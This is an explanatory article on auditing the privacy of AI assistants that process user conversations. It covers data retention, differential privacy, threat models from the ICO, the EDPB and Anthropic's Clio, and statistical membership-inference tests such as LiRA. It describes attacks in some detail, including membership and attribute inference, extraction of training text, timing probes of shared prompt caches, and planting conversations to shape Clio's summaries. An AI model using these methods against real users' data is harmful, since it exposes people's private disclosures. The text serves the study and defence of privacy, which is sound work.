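# Privacy auditing of systems that process user conversations: membership tests, canary tests, and what is lost when an audit step is skipped

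## Where conversation data goes in an LLM system, and what a privacy audit is

A privacy audit tests whether a system's outputs reveal information about individual people. The systems covered here are AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. The companies behind these assistants store users' conversations, train new models on many of them and publish statistics about them. Other people can see what each of these uses produces, and an audit checks whether any of it reveals what a particular user said.

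Marta Lind, an invented user, is 47 and drives a bus in a small town. A neurologist has just told her that she has epilepsy, and she asks an assistant whether she must tell her employer. Late in the conversation, she pastes in the hospital's letter, which contains her name, date of birth and home phone number.

### How often conversations hold something private

The largest measurement so far is *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 100,342 ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot chats gathered in August 2025. People had made these chats public through a share link, many of them apparently unaware that search engines would index the pages. Software replaced obvious identifiers such as e-mail addresses with placeholders, and a language model on the researchers' own machine then graded the privacy risk of what each user had typed. It found privacy risks in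 8,131 conversations, about 8%. Roughly three quarters of the 9,623 separate disclosures were low-risk, typically one isolated detail. Another 2,231 were high-risk or critical, and 327 disclosures concerned health.

The true share is probably higher. The researchers call their figure a lower bound because people had judged these chats fit to share. Their accuracy check, in which three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations, also suggests an undercount. The experts agreed with 83% of the model's flags, but the model had caught only 69% of the chats in which they saw a problem. They found something private in 31 of the 117 chats the model had not flagged. If those 117 resemble the rest of the unflagged chats, which is not certain, the real rate in the collection is closer to 30% than to 8%.

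Marta's late paste is typical, at least of long conversations. In chats long enough for the software to split into pieces, 60% of the disclosures came in the final quarter of the chat.

### The path of one conversation

The provider first logs the conversation. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), a chat stays in the user's account for 18 months by default, or for 72 hours if the user has turned off activity saving. Human reviewers read some chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes the original. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, erases a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days, but it may keep a chat that its automated safety systems flag for up to two years.

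Reviewers are the people most likely to read Marta's words as she typed them. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but this does not remove a name inside a pasted letter. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters could identify at least one person from the chats they were shown.

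Before reusing the text, a provider may run software that masks names and similar details. OpenAI uses a version of its Privacy Filter, a small model that looks for eight kinds of text: names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In Marta's chat, it should mask her name, date of birth and phone number. It has no category for illness, age or occupation, so the staff who train models or study usage would still see a description of a 47-year-old bus driver with epilepsy. In a small town, that may be enough to identify her. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool".

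Conversations may then be used to train models. King and colleagues read the May 2025 privacy policies of six large US developers, added a later change at Anthropic, and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when the company has permission to train on a chat, the material can include the entire related conversation, so a letter pasted at the end of an otherwise harmless chat can be included too. Deleting the chat afterwards keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models already trained.

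At this stage the model leaves the company, though most outsiders see only its answers. Some developers also publish the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that large models can retain details of individual training records and that nobody can withdraw weights after sharing them.

A provider can also have a model write synthetic data, artificial conversations that resemble the real ones, and use or share those in place of the originals. Partner companies or the public may then see them. The danger is that an artificial conversation can match a real one too closely, for example by describing a patient with Marta's age, job and diagnosis. Users may have little say in this. Google tells them that their activity settings do not control the processing of chats to create "anonymized data",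 which may or may not include synthetic text.

Retrieval and memory use the text while the assistant runs. A retrieval system searches a store of documents or past chats and pastes what it finds into the model's input. A memory feature saves notes about a user for later conversations. Ordinarily only Marta would see answers that draw on her notes, but a store shared across a clinic could reveal her details to a colleague or another patient. Information from notes can also leave the company. King and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT can use memories to inform the queries it sends to third-party search providers, so a search company might receive a query shaped by a note about epilepsy.

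Caches leak less obviously, through response times. A provider can save the model's intermediate calculations for one prompt and reuse them for a later prompt that begins with the same text, so the second reply starts sooner. If strangers share a cache, one of them can infer from a fast reply that somebody else recently sent a prompt with that opening. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found seven that shared caches among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers alerted them. OpenAI now separates caches by organization, stores the intermediate calculations rather than the text, and keeps them for at most 24 hours. A health app that serves all its patients through a single account would still need a separate cache key for each patient to guard against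 patients probing for each other's prompts.

Published usage statistics reach the widest audience. Anthropic produces them with Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool as a way to study usage without reading individual chats. Language models sort conversations into groups and write a short description of each group, called a cluster summary. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations and saw only the categories and the percentage of chats in each. Anthropic then released the aggregate data to everyone. Marta's chat might add one to the count for a category of chats about how to discuss a diagnosis at work.

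### Ways of getting a person's data back out

Suppose Marta's employer has a copy of a message she wrote and suspects that she sent it to an epilepsy support service, whose chats a company has used to train a model. The employer gives the model that message along with similar ones. If the model assigns Marta's message an unusually high probability, the message was probably in the training data, which would effectively reveal her diagnosis. This is called membership inference, which means deciding from a system's outputs whether a given record was in its data.

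In attribute inference, an attacker who knows some facts about a person tries to infer a hidden one. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) defines this as a game in which the attacker receives some public facts about a target and the system's outputs, guesses the hidden fact, and wins if the guess is right. For example, a neighbour who knows Marta's age and job and has heard that she collapsed at work might search published summaries for those details to learn what disease she has.

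A correct guess is not always a leak, though. A neighbour with medical training might have guessed epilepsy just from hearing about the collapse. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines that address this. As Brännvall and colleagues explain, the test is to produce the output twice, once with the person's records in the data and once without. If the guess is just as easy to make from the output produced without those records, it rests on general knowledge.

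Extraction means getting a system to reproduce text from its data. An attacker types the first line of the hospital's letter, and the model continues with Marta's name and phone number.

Testers can measure this without using a real patient's data by planting a canary, an invented record, in the data and looking for traces of it in the output. For example, they might write a chat by a nonexistent tram driver whose clinic reference is a random string of twelve characters, train the model on it, and see whether the model ever completes the string. A match that long is very unlikely to occur by chance.

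### Differential privacy, for one record or one user

The comparison with and without a person's data has an exact mathematical form. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, apply it to a system that summarises chats. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has one extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

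Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The two datasets can be compared in either order, so the limit covers both adding a record and removing one. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with Marta's conversation in the data as without it. An attacker who started with even odds that her conversation was there could become at most 73% sure. With ε = 0.1, the maximum is about 52%. These limits hold whatever else the attacker knows. They are usually achieved by adding random noise, which makes the results less precise.

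The δ allows for rare failures, and it needs to be tiny. A procedure that published each conversation word for word with probability one in a million would satisfy the inequality with δ = 0.000001, and across a million conversations it would expose one on average.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on what counts as a record. For Liu and colleagues, a record is one conversation, but Marta, newly diagnosed and worried, may well have ten. *Element Level Differential Privacy* (2019) describes the loss of protection as linear in the number of items a person contributes, so an ε of 1 for each conversation becomes an ε of 10 for all of them together. The factor of 2.7 grows to about 22,000 and the 73% ceiling rises above 99.99%, so the guarantee still holds but gives her almost no protection.

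User-level differential privacy closes that gap by defining neighbouring datasets as those that differ by everything one user contributed. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) treats this as the standard meaning of the term, but notes that Facebook released a large dataset about web links with protection only for single actions. A system may protect only single actions because this requires less noise. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) gives the example of a website where people assess their own symptoms during an epidemic, and where hiding all of a user's visits takes far more noise than hiding one.

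### Three meanings of "audit"

Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* cites "extensive testing, auditing, and benchmarking". That phrase does not specify what kind of auditing took place, which is an important detail.

Clio includes a language model that its designers call the auditor. It reads each finished cluster summary and grades it from 1 (names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (only general details), and a grade of 3 or more counts as acceptable. "Automated privacy checker" is a clearer name, because the model is a filter within the system. If it grades a revealing summary too high, Clio releases the summary and nobody learns of the mistake. Its input is also only the summary's wording, so a sentence about people with kidney infections looks harmless even if the detail came from one patient's chat. Annamalai and colleagues found that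 such checkers missed major leaks.

A statistical test works from outside the filter. Testers run an attack many times under controlled conditions and compare the results with what chance would produce, which also lets them give a confidence level for their findings. To audit caches this way, Gu and colleagues timed 250 replies to prompts that should hit a cache and 250 to prompts that could not. They reported a cache only if a timing gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million tries.

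A positive result of that kind is hard to dispute, but a negative one is much weaker evidence. Brännvall and colleagues stress that a failed attack shows only that this attack, under its assumptions, found nothing. In their example, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. On 1,000 training records, it will raise about one false alarm even if nothing leaks, so a few real leaks would not stand out. The cache study seems to include a real case of a missed detection. Its test found no prompt caching at DeepSeek, although the company had publicly announced it.

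In the remaining kind of audit, outsiders try to identify people. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports one. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London the cluster summaries from its pilot, a description of the harms to look for, $1,000 in credit for using Claude, and two weeks. The team identified nobody, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. People can follow hunches that no fixed test includes, but a failure to identify anyone gives no error rate and depends on the team's time, skill and material. People can sometimes be identified quickly from other material. Northeastern Global News reported that a researcher identified a scientist in interview transcripts that Anthropic had released, with some first results within a day. Those transcripts were full interviews published with the participants'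 agreement, not summaries of private chats.

What an audit team is allowed to do matters as much as the data it receives. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the Imperial College result does not rule out their own attack, in which the attacker inserts conversations before the summaries are written. Anthropic had considered that possibility and judged it too difficult for the reward. A team that receives only finished summaries cannot determine which of them is right, because it cannot insert conversations and see what happens.

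## Deciding which attacker and which outputs to test

Anthropic and its critics disagree about planted conversations because they assume different attackers. Security researchers write such assumptions down in a threat model, a description of who might attack a system and how. An audit can only find leaks that the attacker in its threat model could look for.

Suppose testers want to know whether published chat summaries put Marta at risk. They must choose the attacker's goal, which could be to learn her diagnosis or just to prove that she used the assistant. They must also choose what the attacker already knows. A stranger may know nothing about her, while a colleague knows her job, her age and the day she collapsed. The attacker's access matters too, since someone who reads the summaries has less to work with than someone who holds the weights of a model trained on her chats. The testers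 then decide whether the attacker can add conversations to the data, and how much time, money and computing power to allow. Finally, they decide whether the attacker must name Marta to succeed or only narrow the candidates to, for example, five people.

### How one assumption reverses a result

The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) gives the example of a company that publishes the total it pays its engineers, €550,000 a year. Nobody can work out an individual salary from that figure alone. However, an internal report lists six engineers and puts the cost of the five-person product engineering team at €480,000, so the sixth engineer must earn €70,000.

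The published total passes if the testers assume that the attacker cannot get the internal report, but fails if they give the attacker the report and change nothing else. Both results are correct because the total exposes the engineer only to people who can read the report, which is everyone if the report is public.

The rule for what counts as a successful attack can matter just as much. In another of the EDPB's examples, an attacker estimates the salary of everyone in a large organisation, but only one estimate is reliable and the attacker cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as a breach. If the attacker could identify the reliable estimate, that one estimate would count as a breach, because a dataset is anonymous only if it protects everyone in it.

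### The motivated intruder

Anthropic took its attacker, the "motivated intruder", from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* tells organisations to imagine this intruder before they release data they believe to be anonymous. The intruder is reasonably competent, wants to identify someone, and can use the internet, libraries, public records and AI chatbots. They may also question people who know the target. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the test was already in the ICO's 2012 code and that the tribunal for information rights cases also recognises it.

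The intruder may be someone who knows the target. The ICO lists estranged partners and stalkers alongside journalists and industrial spies, and it asks testers to consider whether the intruder knows that the target is in the data. In one of its examples, an employee sees an absence statistic and realises that it describes a colleague on long-term sick leave. Marta's colleagues could recognise her in a similar way.

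Private knowledge is hard to test for because nobody can list everything that a target's acquaintances know. The ICO therefore advises testers to begin with recorded facts, and to treat personal knowledge as a significant risk only if they have a reasonable basis for doing so. It also advises them to assume a more capable or determined attacker when the data is more valuable. For financial records or confidential files, testers should consider attackers who have specialist equipment or are willing to break the law.

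A lucky guess does not count as a successful attack. The ICO gives the example of a bike-sharing service that publishes the approximate distance each bike has travelled. Someone who knows a keen cyclist might guess that she rode one of the bikes with a high total, but many bikes have similar totals and nothing in the data confirms the guess. The ICO does not treat such a guess as a disclosure of personal data, even if it is right. This guidance may change, because the ICO has been reviewing it since the UK amended its data protection law in June 2025.

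### The three European criteria

The EDPB starts from the data instead of the attacker. Its draft sets three criteria, and data that meet all of them count as anonymous:

- **No record isolation:** the data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person. A table in which only one row describes a 47-year-old bus driver with epilepsy fails.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere, such as a local news story about a driver who collapsed at work.
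- **No inference:** the data support no specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. "Specific" means that the conclusion concerns one identifiable person. "Meaningful" means that it could affect that person's rights or interests, that it relies on the data, and that general knowledge would not have been enough to reach it.

Membership inference falls under the last criterion. The EDPB's example is a dataset about a rowing club from which a reader can infer that Alex is a member.

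If a criterion is failed, the organisation must investigate further before reaching a conclusion. In particular, it must check whether anyone could use the isolated or linked record to single out a real person.

Statistics about groups can also reveal information about individuals, sometimes because of what is missing from them. In one of the EDPB's examples, a manager receives only the totals from an anonymous staff survey. The whole team took part, and nobody rated the company's attitude to mistakes above 3 out of 5, so the manager now knows that every member of the team is critical of it.

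In the draft, the EDPB also cautions against leaving out an attacker on the grounds that nobody would be motivated to identify the people in the data, because motives are hard to establish and change over time, and identification can happen by accident. Testers may still weigh what an attacker would gain against the cost and effort of an attack. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce that cost and effort by running known attacks and gathering scattered public information about a target.

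These guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026 and had published no final version by early December. The law they are based on may also change, because the EU is negotiating amendments to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October to keep the existing definition of personal data, on which the guidelines rest. They still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

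### Anthropic's threat model

Anthropic published its threat model in August 2026 along with the aggregate data from its research pilot. The model takes its attacker from the ICO and its test of anonymity from the EDPB's draft. It covers only the data that Anthropic shares with outside researchers, so it excludes an employee who reads Marta's chat and a hacker who breaks into the company's servers. Anthropic has revised the text since the Imperial College team worked from it.

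Anthropic lists four harms:

- **Identity linkage** connects a particular person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it, such as their bankruptcy.
- **Attribute disclosure** reveals a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness, even if the data never state it.
- **Small-group disclosure** attaches a fact to the members of a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation.
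- **Organisational disclosure** exposes an organisation's non-public activity, such as a company's unannounced product. Anthropic regards this as a matter of commercial confidentiality but includes it anyway.

Anthropic's list excludes learning that some Claude users are looking for work, because this is true of millions of people and exposes none of them. It also excludes findings that are merely embarrassing, and attempts to make a topic look more popular than it is, which Anthropic considers a threat to the research rather than to privacy.

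#### Counts that readers can recover

Anthropic withholds any group with too few users, but readers can sometimes work out what is missing. In Anthropic's example, a study sorts a cluster of 100 conversations by how frustrated the user was. The published figures are 70% "low" and 29% "medium", so the remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic counts this kind of inference as a harm only if it leads to one of the four harms on its list.

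That is reasonable as a definition of harm, since nobody learns whose conversation it was, but it would be a poor reason to stop testing. A category with one conversation in it is a combination of details unique to one person, which the first European criterion forbids. The EDPB also warns that an inference that identifies nobody may still help an attacker make one that does. An auditor who recovers a count of one should therefore try to identify the person.

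Anthropic sees little danger in combining results from several studies, because each study draws its own random sample of conversations from its own time window. It would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample. The EDPB likewise observes that combining statistics is most revealing when they all come from the same original data.

#### What the attacker knows

Anthropic assumes that the attacker has all the published data and understands the method, including prompts much like the ones Clio uses. The attacker also knows which questions the researchers asked, how many conversations they sampled and how long the sampling window was. This demanding assumption is a good one because the protection then does not depend on keeping the method secret. The attacker can also use the most capable AI models available. Anthropic sets no fixed budget, and it offered the Imperial College team more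 credit if they needed it.

The threat model is weaker on outside knowledge. Anthropic allows the attacker any information "a member of the public could reasonably obtain", such as news archives, social media, public records and other collections of chats. Read strictly, this excludes the colleague who saw Marta collapse, although the ICO's intruder may be an acquaintance or may ask one.

The EDPB does accept leaving acquaintances out as possible attackers in some circumstances. In its example, a research institute holds a table of medical data, and anyone who knew a patient was in the table and knew a few facts about them could look up the diagnosis. The institute may disregard friends and relatives because it keeps the table under tight security and a leak is very unlikely to reach them. Anthropic cannot use that argument for data it has put on the public internet. The summaries may well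 be too general for a colleague to learn anything, but a team of strangers working from public sources is not a good test of that.

#### When an attack succeeds

Anthropic accepts that an attacker can compromise privacy by narrowing the data to a short list of real candidates, even without identifying a single person, depending on the subject. It would be much less concerned about an attacker narrowing a cluster about swimming to twenty people than a cluster about ending a relationship.

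This is stricter than the ICO's requirement that an attacker be reasonably certain the information concerns one person and not another, and it is harder to apply. Two auditors could both narrow a cluster about epilepsy to twenty bus drivers and disagree about whether they had found a breach. Testers can avoid this by deciding before they start how small a group counts as a breach for each kind of subject.

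#### Attackers who influence the data

Anthropic assumes an outsider who only reads what it publishes. It considered two people who might do more and judged neither a serious risk.

One attacker plants conversations, hoping to push a target's chat into a cluster small enough to reveal something about the target. Anthropic announces the sampling window only after a study, so this attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted chats would have to be picked at random from a huge volume of traffic, form a cluster large enough to publish, and pass automated and human review. Even then, they would change only a few general descriptions. Anthropic weighs that effort against the reward, which is legitimate under the European draft, but the reward depends on the attacker, and a stalker may value one fact about one person very highly.

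The other attacker is a malicious researcher who designs a study to expose someone. Anthropic argues that this person could do little harm, because researchers never see individual conversations or run the tool themselves. Staff review each study's design and try it first on WildChat, a public collection of AI chats, where they can see what the questions produce.

The trial run might not expose a malicious question. During the pilot, Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative chats. This affected accuracy rather than privacy, but a carefully written malicious question might also behave differently on the real data. Anthropic's staff would then have to catch it when they read the finished clusters. They read every cluster in the pilot.

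### Testing whether a trained model is anonymous

Marta's words may also be in a model trained on her chats. Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether such a model counts as personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so regulators must judge each one separately. Before treating a model as anonymous, they should be satisfied that, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone will extract personal data directly from the model or obtain it by asking the model questions, even by accident.

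The answer therefore depends on which output the testers examine. A company might train its assistant to refuse requests for phone numbers. Testers typing into the chat window might then never see Marta's number, while someone with the weights could still recover it. The EDPB acknowledges that such measures may do nothing against direct extraction, and it wants regulators to consider direct access as well as queries. Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one open to the public, where nobody knows who will attack it or how.

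Like Brännvall and colleagues, the EDPB treats a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the testers tried. Its December 2024 list of attacks includes membership and attribute inference, regurgitation (the model repeating its training text), and methods that reconstruct training data from a model. A company that tested only for regurgitation could truthfully report that its model never repeated the hospital's letter, but it would not know whether Marta's employer could find out that her messages were in the training data.

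The EDPB wants companies to keep the threat model on file, along with a record of who tested the model, when, how thoroughly and with what results. If a regulator cannot confirm from these documents that the company took effective measures, it may find that the company failed its legal duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything from the model.

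## Membership tests on models trained on conversations

A company can test whether Marta's employer could learn that her messages were in the training data by running the employer's attack itself on records whose membership it already knows. The attack works because training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text in its data, so the model usually predicts that text slightly better than similar text from elsewhere. Testers measure how well the model predicts a text with the loss, which is lower when the prediction is better. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text.

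### Running the test

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to hand the attacker one of those records or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must say which kind of record it is. An audit plays this game many times:

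1. Split a collection of conversations at random into two halves. The half used for training contains the members, and the held-out half contains the non-members.
2. Train a model on the members, in the same way as the model the company wants to release.
3. Compute the model's loss on every record in both halves.
4. Train reference models in the same way on other random halves of the collection. About half of them will lack any given record, and their losses show what to expect from a model trained without it.
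5. Use the comparison to give each record a score, with a high score pointing to membership.
6. Choose a threshold and call every record above it a member. The true positive rate is the share of members correctly called members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members wrongly called members.
7. Repeat the count for every possible threshold and plot one rate against the other.

A strict threshold causes few false alarms but misses many members. For an attacker who guesses at random, the two rates are equal at every threshold, so the plot is a straight diagonal. Researchers often summarise the plot with the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

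### The likelihood-ratio attack

Reference models take a lot of compute to train, but without them the test cannot distinguish text the model trained on from text that is easy to predict. Almost any model will predict a polite e-mail to a landlord well, whether or not it trained on it. Marta's chat contains a pasted hospital letter full of names and numbers, so its loss will be fairly high even in a model that trained on it.

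Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) therefore tests whether the loss is unusual for that particular record:

Λ(x) = p_in(s) / p_out(s)

Here s is the tested model's loss on record x. The testers fit one bell curve, p_in, to the losses on x from the reference models that trained on it, and another, p_out, to the losses from those that did not. Λ is the height of p_in at s divided by the height of p_out at s, and a value above 1 favours membership.

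Suppose the loss on Marta's chat averages 2.0 in models trained on it and 2.3 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The tested model's loss is 2.05. That is half a standard deviation from the first average and two and a half from the second, so

Λ = e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e³ ≈ 20

A loss of about 2.05 is 20 times as likely if the model was trained on Marta's chat as if it was not. For the landlord e-mail, suppose the two averages are 1.00 and 1.02, the standard deviation is again 0.1, and the tested model's loss is 0.95. The ratio is only about 1.1. Ranking by loss alone would make the e-mail seem more likely to be a member, although the LiRA ratios show that the evidence is much stronger for Marta's chat.

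LiRA uses a ratio because of a theorem in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which shows that at any given false positive rate, no test can find more members than one based on the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces each model to a single number and assumes those numbers follow bell curves, so a better attack may exist.

### Why average accuracy is a poor measure

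Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on every user. The first completely exposes one user in a thousand, even though its average accuracy is the same as that of the second, which is practically useless.

The loss-only attack gave a similar result on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 held out. The attack was right 60% of the time, but it could not reliably identify members. Of the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Its success came from reliably identifying non-members, which made up all of the 1% of pictures with the highest losses.

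"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At such low rates, the paper's likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

Measuring such a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of held-out data. With 10,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% means ten false alarms. With 200, a single false alarm is 0.5%, so a company that tests on a few hundred chats cannot measure how the attack performs at stricter thresholds.

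### Strong attacks on language models

Training even one large language model is so expensive that most researchers had attacked these models without using reference models. Those attacks often did little better than chance, which could mean either that the models leaked little or that the attacks were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tried to settle this by running LiRA at a much larger scale. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture on C4, a large collection of web text. Most of their attacks used 128 reference models, about 64 of which had been trained on any given record.

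In the main experiment, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (a single weight) and used each record once, as is common in large training runs.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. More reference models would not have raised the AUC much, because doubling the number trained on each record from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. The AUC showed no clear trend with model size, partly because the larger models also had more training data. When Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million records, larger models leaked more.

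The largest of these models is far smaller than a current commercial assistant, so the numbers may not apply to one. They do show that a strong attack can find traces of records that a model trained on only once.

#### How stable the decisions are

An AUC averages over many records, but Marta cares about her own. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same roughly 500,000 records, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the data. They then ran the same attack on each model.

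The overall AUC varied little across the copies (0.752 ± 0.007), but the decisions on individual members varied a lot. At a false positive rate of 2%, the decisions on about 18% of members split so evenly across the copies that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Including members whose decisions were nearly as unstable raises the share to about 40%. For non-members, the figures were 0.03% and 0.2%.

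Hayes and colleagues conclude that, for such records, even a correct verdict does not provide reliable knowledge about membership. A positive verdict is still some evidence, since only 2% of non-members receive one at this threshold. The instability is a bigger problem when an audit of one model fails to detect Marta's chat, because a second model trained on exactly the same data may still expose it.

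One likely cause is the order of the data. Records that came late in training were easier to detect, probably because later training partly overwrites the traces of earlier records. Longer records and those with rarer words also tended to be easier to detect, so a long chat that includes a pasted hospital letter may be at higher risk.

The records most exposed to membership inference were not especially easy to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 most exposed records for one model, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. They found no correlation between membership inference risk and extraction risk, so a company needs to test for both.

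### Pre-training and fine-tuning

These results are for pre-training, in which a model is trained on an enormous collection of records, most of them used about once. Companies may also fine-tune models on conversations, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, selected set. Fine-tuning often goes through that set several times, which makes its records much easier to detect.

Hayes and colleagues measured how repeated passes through the training data affect membership tests. With a 44-million-parameter model, one pass through the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, while two passes through half of it, the same total amount of training, gave 0.744. With a 140-million-parameter model and about 500,000 records, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three, and close to 1 after thirteen.

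They trained these models from scratch, so the exact figures do not apply to fine-tuning. Still, a clinic that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand patient chats, with several passes over the data, should expect far more leakage than the pre-training results suggest. It can also run a better test, because each reference model can start from the same pre-trained model and needs only the short fine-tuning stage.

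However, fine-tuning does not always make conversations easy to detect. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters whose training data are public. The developers used real conversations from WildChat for fine-tuning. Among the attacks that worked reasonably well overall, the average AUC on these conversations was 0.62, the same as on web pages from pre-training. The average was 0.50, equal to chance, on another set derived from WildChat, which the developers used later to train the model on people's preferences between answers.

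The type of text mattered more than the training stage. The same attacks averaged 0.88 and 0.90 on two sets of school-level maths problems, although one came from fine-tuning and the other from an earlier stage. The number of times a record appeared in the data did not explain the difference.

The results for WildChat are only mildly reassuring. None of the 18 attacks used a large set of reference models, as LiRA does, and a company that holds the data can run that stronger test. The fine-tuning comparison also used only about 225 members and 225 non-members for each model, too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

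### When the data give the answer away

All of this depends on the random split in step 1. An outsider testing a finished model usually has no such split and must find non-members afterwards. Text written after the model's training ended is the obvious choice, but it differs from the training data in ways unrelated to the model.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how serious this flaw is. They built simple classifiers with no access to any model for eight published datasets used to test membership attacks. These "blind" classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight datasets.

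One of the datasets, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best published attack found 43% of the members. A rule that only checked the dates mentioned in the text found 52%, and a classifier that checked which words appeared found 95%. An attack can therefore score highly on this dataset whether or not the model leaks.

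Narrowing the gap in time helps less than expected. Another dataset is used to compare scientific papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a term linked to a conference deadline. A blind word list still slightly outperformed the best attack, identifying 2.7% of members compared with the attack's 2.5%, both at a false positive rate of 1%.

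The same thing could easily happen with conversations. If a company trains on chats from the spring and uses chats from the autumn as non-members, any mention of a phone released in September reveals that a chat is a non-member. If the members come from an epilepsy support service and the non-members from a general assistant, the word "seizure" will identify a chat as a member.

This flaw can also hide a leak, so a company cannot assume that a mismatched test only overstates leakage. Shi and colleagues built one version of their test with members and non-members carefully matched and another without the matching. On a collection of mathematical web pages, removing the matching raised the AUC of a loss-based attack by 0.29. It lowered the AUC of a closely related attack, which divides the loss by how well the text compresses, by 0.31.

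The best protection is to set the non-members aside at random before training. If that is no longer possible, testers can match the two groups and then check the result with a blind classifier. Shi and colleagues matched word frequencies throughout, and dates and text quality where they could. Their blind classifier then scored within 0.02 of chance on every type of text.

They also discarded candidate non-members if at least 20% of their 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. Such overlap matters for chats as well. If Marta pasted the same hospital letter into two conversations and only one of them was in the training data, the other would count as a non-member even though the model had been trained on the letter.

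### Testing a model that is already trained

Two methods published in 2026 try to provide what membership tests on a finished model lack. One supplies non-members that match the members, and the other replaces the reference models.

#### Natural identifiers

In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) use random strings already in the training data as canaries, so nobody has to plant any. Examples include shortened web links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from a file or message. Anyone who knows the format can generate more strings of the same kind. The new strings are almost certainly absent from the training data, and no date or topic distinguishes them from the original ones.

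For each of 100 real strings, the testers generate 127 others and rank all 128 by how strongly the model's behaviour suggests it trained on each one. If the model did not train on the dataset, each real string is equally likely to land anywhere in its ranking. The testers then check whether the real strings' positions are spread as evenly as chance would predict.

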